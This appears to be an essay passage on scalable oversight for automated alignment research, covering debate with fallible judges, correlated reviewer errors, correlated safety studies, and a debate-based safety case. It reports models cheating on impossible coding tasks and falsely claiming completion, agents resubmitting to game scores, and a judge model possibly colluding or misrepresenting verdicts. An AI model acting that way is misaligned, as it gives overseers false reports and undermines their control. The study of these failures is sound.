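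Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The hidden benchmarks were also designed to test for failures that people already understood. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that choosing what to measure is a conceptual task with no verifiable signal of progress. He adds that people may be better at training well-behaved models than at measuring how well models behave. In that case, optimising for the best available measures could make the models worse.

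### A debate that tolerates some wrong answers

Researchers could design a procedure that works even when judges are sometimes wrong, instead of proving that judges are reliable on unknown questions. The theorems about debate treat people's answers as correct by definition. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

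Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. At the start, Bob marks up to a fixed share, say 1%, of all the questions a person might have to answer. If the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. When both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive every pattern of errors that fits within the 1%.

Under these rules, the 1880 debate about the aether could end differently. Suppose Alice now argues that the aether exists. The physicists still answer that every wave needs a medium, but Bob has marked that question, so he changes the answer and wins. He doesn't have to know that the physicists are mistaken. He could defeat a true claim in the same way if it depended on a single answer. To beat him, Alice needs several arguments that depend on different answers, so that he can't mark enough of them. If the physicists' mistake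 affects more than 1% of questions, she may still find an argument for the aether that he can't block.

A list of all the marked questions would be far too long to write down, so the protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks it whether it would mark a given question, restoring it to its saved state each time. The judge also asks the copy about randomly chosen questions, to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Irving's result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. He suspects something similar holds for weaker ones, but he isn't confident.

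### One per cent of which questions

People may be right about 99% of the questions they usually meet, but debaters ask a different mix of questions. Suppose people get 10,000 out of a million everyday questions wrong. If trained debaters keep steering towards 500 of those 10,000, every human answer in their debates will be wrong, although people's everyday error rate is still 1%.

Irving points out that developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, so they could apply the limit to those questions. They would then assume that people are right about 99% of the questions that debaters choose. That is a stronger assumption, because a debater defending a false claim has an incentive to choose questions that people get wrong.

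Wei Dai asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone could measure the share of wrong answers, since many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving suggested two options. In some cases, a team with more expertise and time could give more accurate answers, which would show roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could increase Bob's share until debates stopped being useful for the work they wanted done, such as AI safety research, and then reduce it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing".

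The weakness of that option is that developers will set the margin for error to keep debates useful, even if people make more errors than it allows. If people are wrong about 3% of questions, and debates stop being useful once Bob can change 2% of the answers, developers will choose a share below 2%. The protocol will then seem to work, but its guarantee will not cover a 3% error rate.

Dai also suspected that very few arguments would survive Bob's changes. He imagined a debate about one program, with a judge who could consult a perfect authority on which programs halt. Bob could mark every question bearing on that program, because these would be a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the authority's help. Irving's reply did not address this objection, which may also apply to human judges. A dispute about one experiment might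 involve 200 questions, which is far less than 1% of a million.

Developers could instead let Bob change only 1% of the answers relevant to each dispute. But then they would have to assume that people's errors never cluster in one subject, as they did in physicists' beliefs about the aether. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, noted that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. An error rate measured in a calm laboratory may therefore understate how often people err in a debate against a capable model. Researchers know little about such effects. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the human judgements on which alignment training depends "strikingly under-examined".

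### Why errors collect where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues apply these worries to plans to automate alignment research, in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. They expect the research to contain errors even if no agent is trying to sabotage it, and they expect most of these errors to be of the kinds that reviewers overlook.

Suppose 100 of an agent's papers contain one error each. Half have a coding mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time. The other half read too much into a test result, which reviewers catch 10% of the time. The reviewers reject 50 papers, and 45 of the 50 they approve read too much into a test result. If the agent trains on the approved papers and its later errors have the same mix as theirs, reviewers will catch only 18 of the next 100 errors. The reviewers are as skilled as before and would still score 90% on a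 test with planted coding mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Later, agents may produce arguments that no reviewer can follow. Agents can also write far more papers than people can, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

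Current models make many errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Reviewers can catch many of these errors because the tests are simple to inspect. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Nobody has comparable figures for errors of judgement in research, so the prediction that reviewers will miss more of them is supported only by argument.

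### How ten sound studies can mislead

Even if every study is correct, people can draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. All ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, so if that theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless as evidence.

Suppose the chance that a model is unsafe is 20% before anyone studies it, so the odds are 1 to 4. Ten studies then give favourable results, each of which is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, every result divides the odds by three, and the odds that the model is unsafe become

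(1/4) / 3^10 = 1/236,196,

or about 4 in a million.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case an unsafe model gets the same results as a safe one. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe and, for simplicity, that the 800 safe ones always get favourable results. The assumption fails for 20 of the unsafe models, so those 20 pass all ten studies. The other 180 almost never do. About 820 models therefore pass, and 20 of them, or 2.4%, are unsafe. That is nearly 6,000 times the risk you would calculate by treating the studies as independent.

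| Favourable studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that a shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely help, because they all rely on the same assumption and would share any error it causes. One more study that did not rely on that assumption would lower the risk from 2.4% to 0.8%, a larger reduction than a thousand more studies that relied on it could achieve.

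The calculation is easy because the chance that the assumption fails is given. In real research, people may not have noticed that the studies share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that checking pairs of studies may not reveal the link. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results look unrelated, but together they determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that ruled this out becomes unreliable at the same time.

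One response is to rely on fewer studies, which makes the links easier to examine. But if an AI agent picks the few that matter most, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent could periodically run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. Researchers would score these by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read, although the new studies could inherit an assumption that all the old ones shared.

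### What a safety case for debate assumes about its judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at AISI, lists what developers would have to establish before relying on a model trained by debate. In its example, the model does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

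People could not judge all the debates in training, so a model that imitates human judges decides them. The argument therefore requires limits on two systematic errors, which are how far people's verdicts depart from the truth and how far the model's verdicts depart from people's. It does not cover random errors.

The proposed evidence that human judges are reliable comes from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with correct answers, but according to the sketch, accuracy there might not carry over to other subjects. Where there are no correct answers, researchers could check that the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but this would leave any unknown biases in place. No one knows how low the error rate has to be. The main worry about the model that imitates human judges is that it might misrepresent their judgement on purpose, perhaps by colluding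 with the model in training. Developers could try to show that it can't do this, but they may be unable to show this for a judge capable enough to be useful.

These limits matter because the safety case allows the model to make some errors, as long as it can't make enough to sabotage the research. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a session, and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If the judges' systematic errors have let the true rate rise to 1%, the chance is 54%. A model that coordinated its errors could do more damage with fewer of them, so the sketch assumes every error has the worst possible effect.

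UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and it does not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most safety cases for AI alignment try to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate proposal partly meets this criticism, because developers would keep judging and retraining the model during use. But they would use the same judges, so a systematic error that survived the original training would probably survive the retraining too.

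### Tests that stand in for unknown answers

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing judges on questions that only experts can answer, as in sandwiching. For example, a novice might assess a contract with help from an AI critic, and researchers would compare the novice's verdict with a lawyer's. Failure would be more informative than success. A critic that can't help a novice reach the lawyer's verdict will probably not help a lawyer with a contract that no lawyer understands. But if the critic does help the novice, it may be because human experts could already answer the question. The test also can't detect mistakes that the experts make.

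They also suggest using research that scientists finished after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised the results, and its answers can be checked against an experiment instead of an expert's opinion. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from an unfinished project and see whether it came to the same conclusion as the scientists eventually did. This is closer to the real task, because nobody knew the answer at that stage.

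Such projects are still an unusual sample because they include only questions that researchers settled within a few years. A recent result may also be wrong. A judge with training data up to 1880, tested on physics papers from the next five years, might have scored well by treating the aether as real. The supply of suitable projects also shrinks whenever developers train a model on newer data. Bowkis and colleagues propose using older, weaker models for some experiments because more research has appeared since their training ended, but the results would then have to hold for stronger models.

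Irving's remark about spending more resources suggests a further test, in which ordinary reviewers decide most cases and developers have a stronger judge, a panel of specialists with much more time, reconsider a random sample. Unlike the other two tests, this one uses the questions that people want to rely on the reviewers to decide.

The panel can reveal only mistakes that it does not share. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the panel is wrong on 4%, all of which the reviewers also get wrong. The two then disagree on 6% of questions, so developers who trusted the panel would conclude that reviewers are wrong 6% of the time. If an even better panel disagreed with the first on only 1%, developers might think they were close to the truth, but the panels would also rarely disagree if they shared the same mistaken beliefs. As Popper held about truth in general, no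 test identifies the correct answers. Developers must also reserve the panel for testing, because a model trained on its verdicts could learn its weaknesses too.

None of these tests checks whether a judge can combine related pieces of evidence. To test this, Bowkis and colleagues propose asking agents to predict events that depend on one another. An agent might have to estimate the chance that ten flights from the same airport will all be late. If each flight is late 20% of the time and the delays are independent, the chance is about one in ten million, but the real chance is higher because a single snowstorm can delay them all. Researchers can score such predictions within a day, but an agent that accounts for snowstorms might still miss an assumption shared by ten papers about AI.

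### Whether alignment research can learn from its mistakes

Optimists can reply that science has advanced for centuries with fallible judges. Whole fields have rejected good ideas and spent years on bad ones, yet physicists still arrived at relativity and quantum mechanics. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and they attribute this progress to repeated correction, in which scientists build on a mistaken idea until something fails and then revise it. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are not.

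They answer that science could safely learn from its mistakes. Physicists lost time and effort to the aether, but nobody's life depended on it. If developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it, when they can no longer undo the damage.

This answer is convincing for some decisions but weak for others. A wrong theory about why small models flatter their users does little harm, and researchers can find the mistake and try again, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with hundreds of training methods. But when developers are deciding whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe, one wrong verdict may be enough to cause it. They can put that decision off by first using each system where mistakes do little damage, as in the offline data centre, and correcting the errors they find.

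What developers learn about a model in low-stakes settings will help with later decisions only if the model behaves the same way when its mistakes can do serious harm. UK AISI limits its safety case to low-stakes settings partly for this reason. Where a few errors could do great harm, developers can't rely on correcting the model as they go, and they would need separate evidence that its good behaviour wasn't just a response to being in training.
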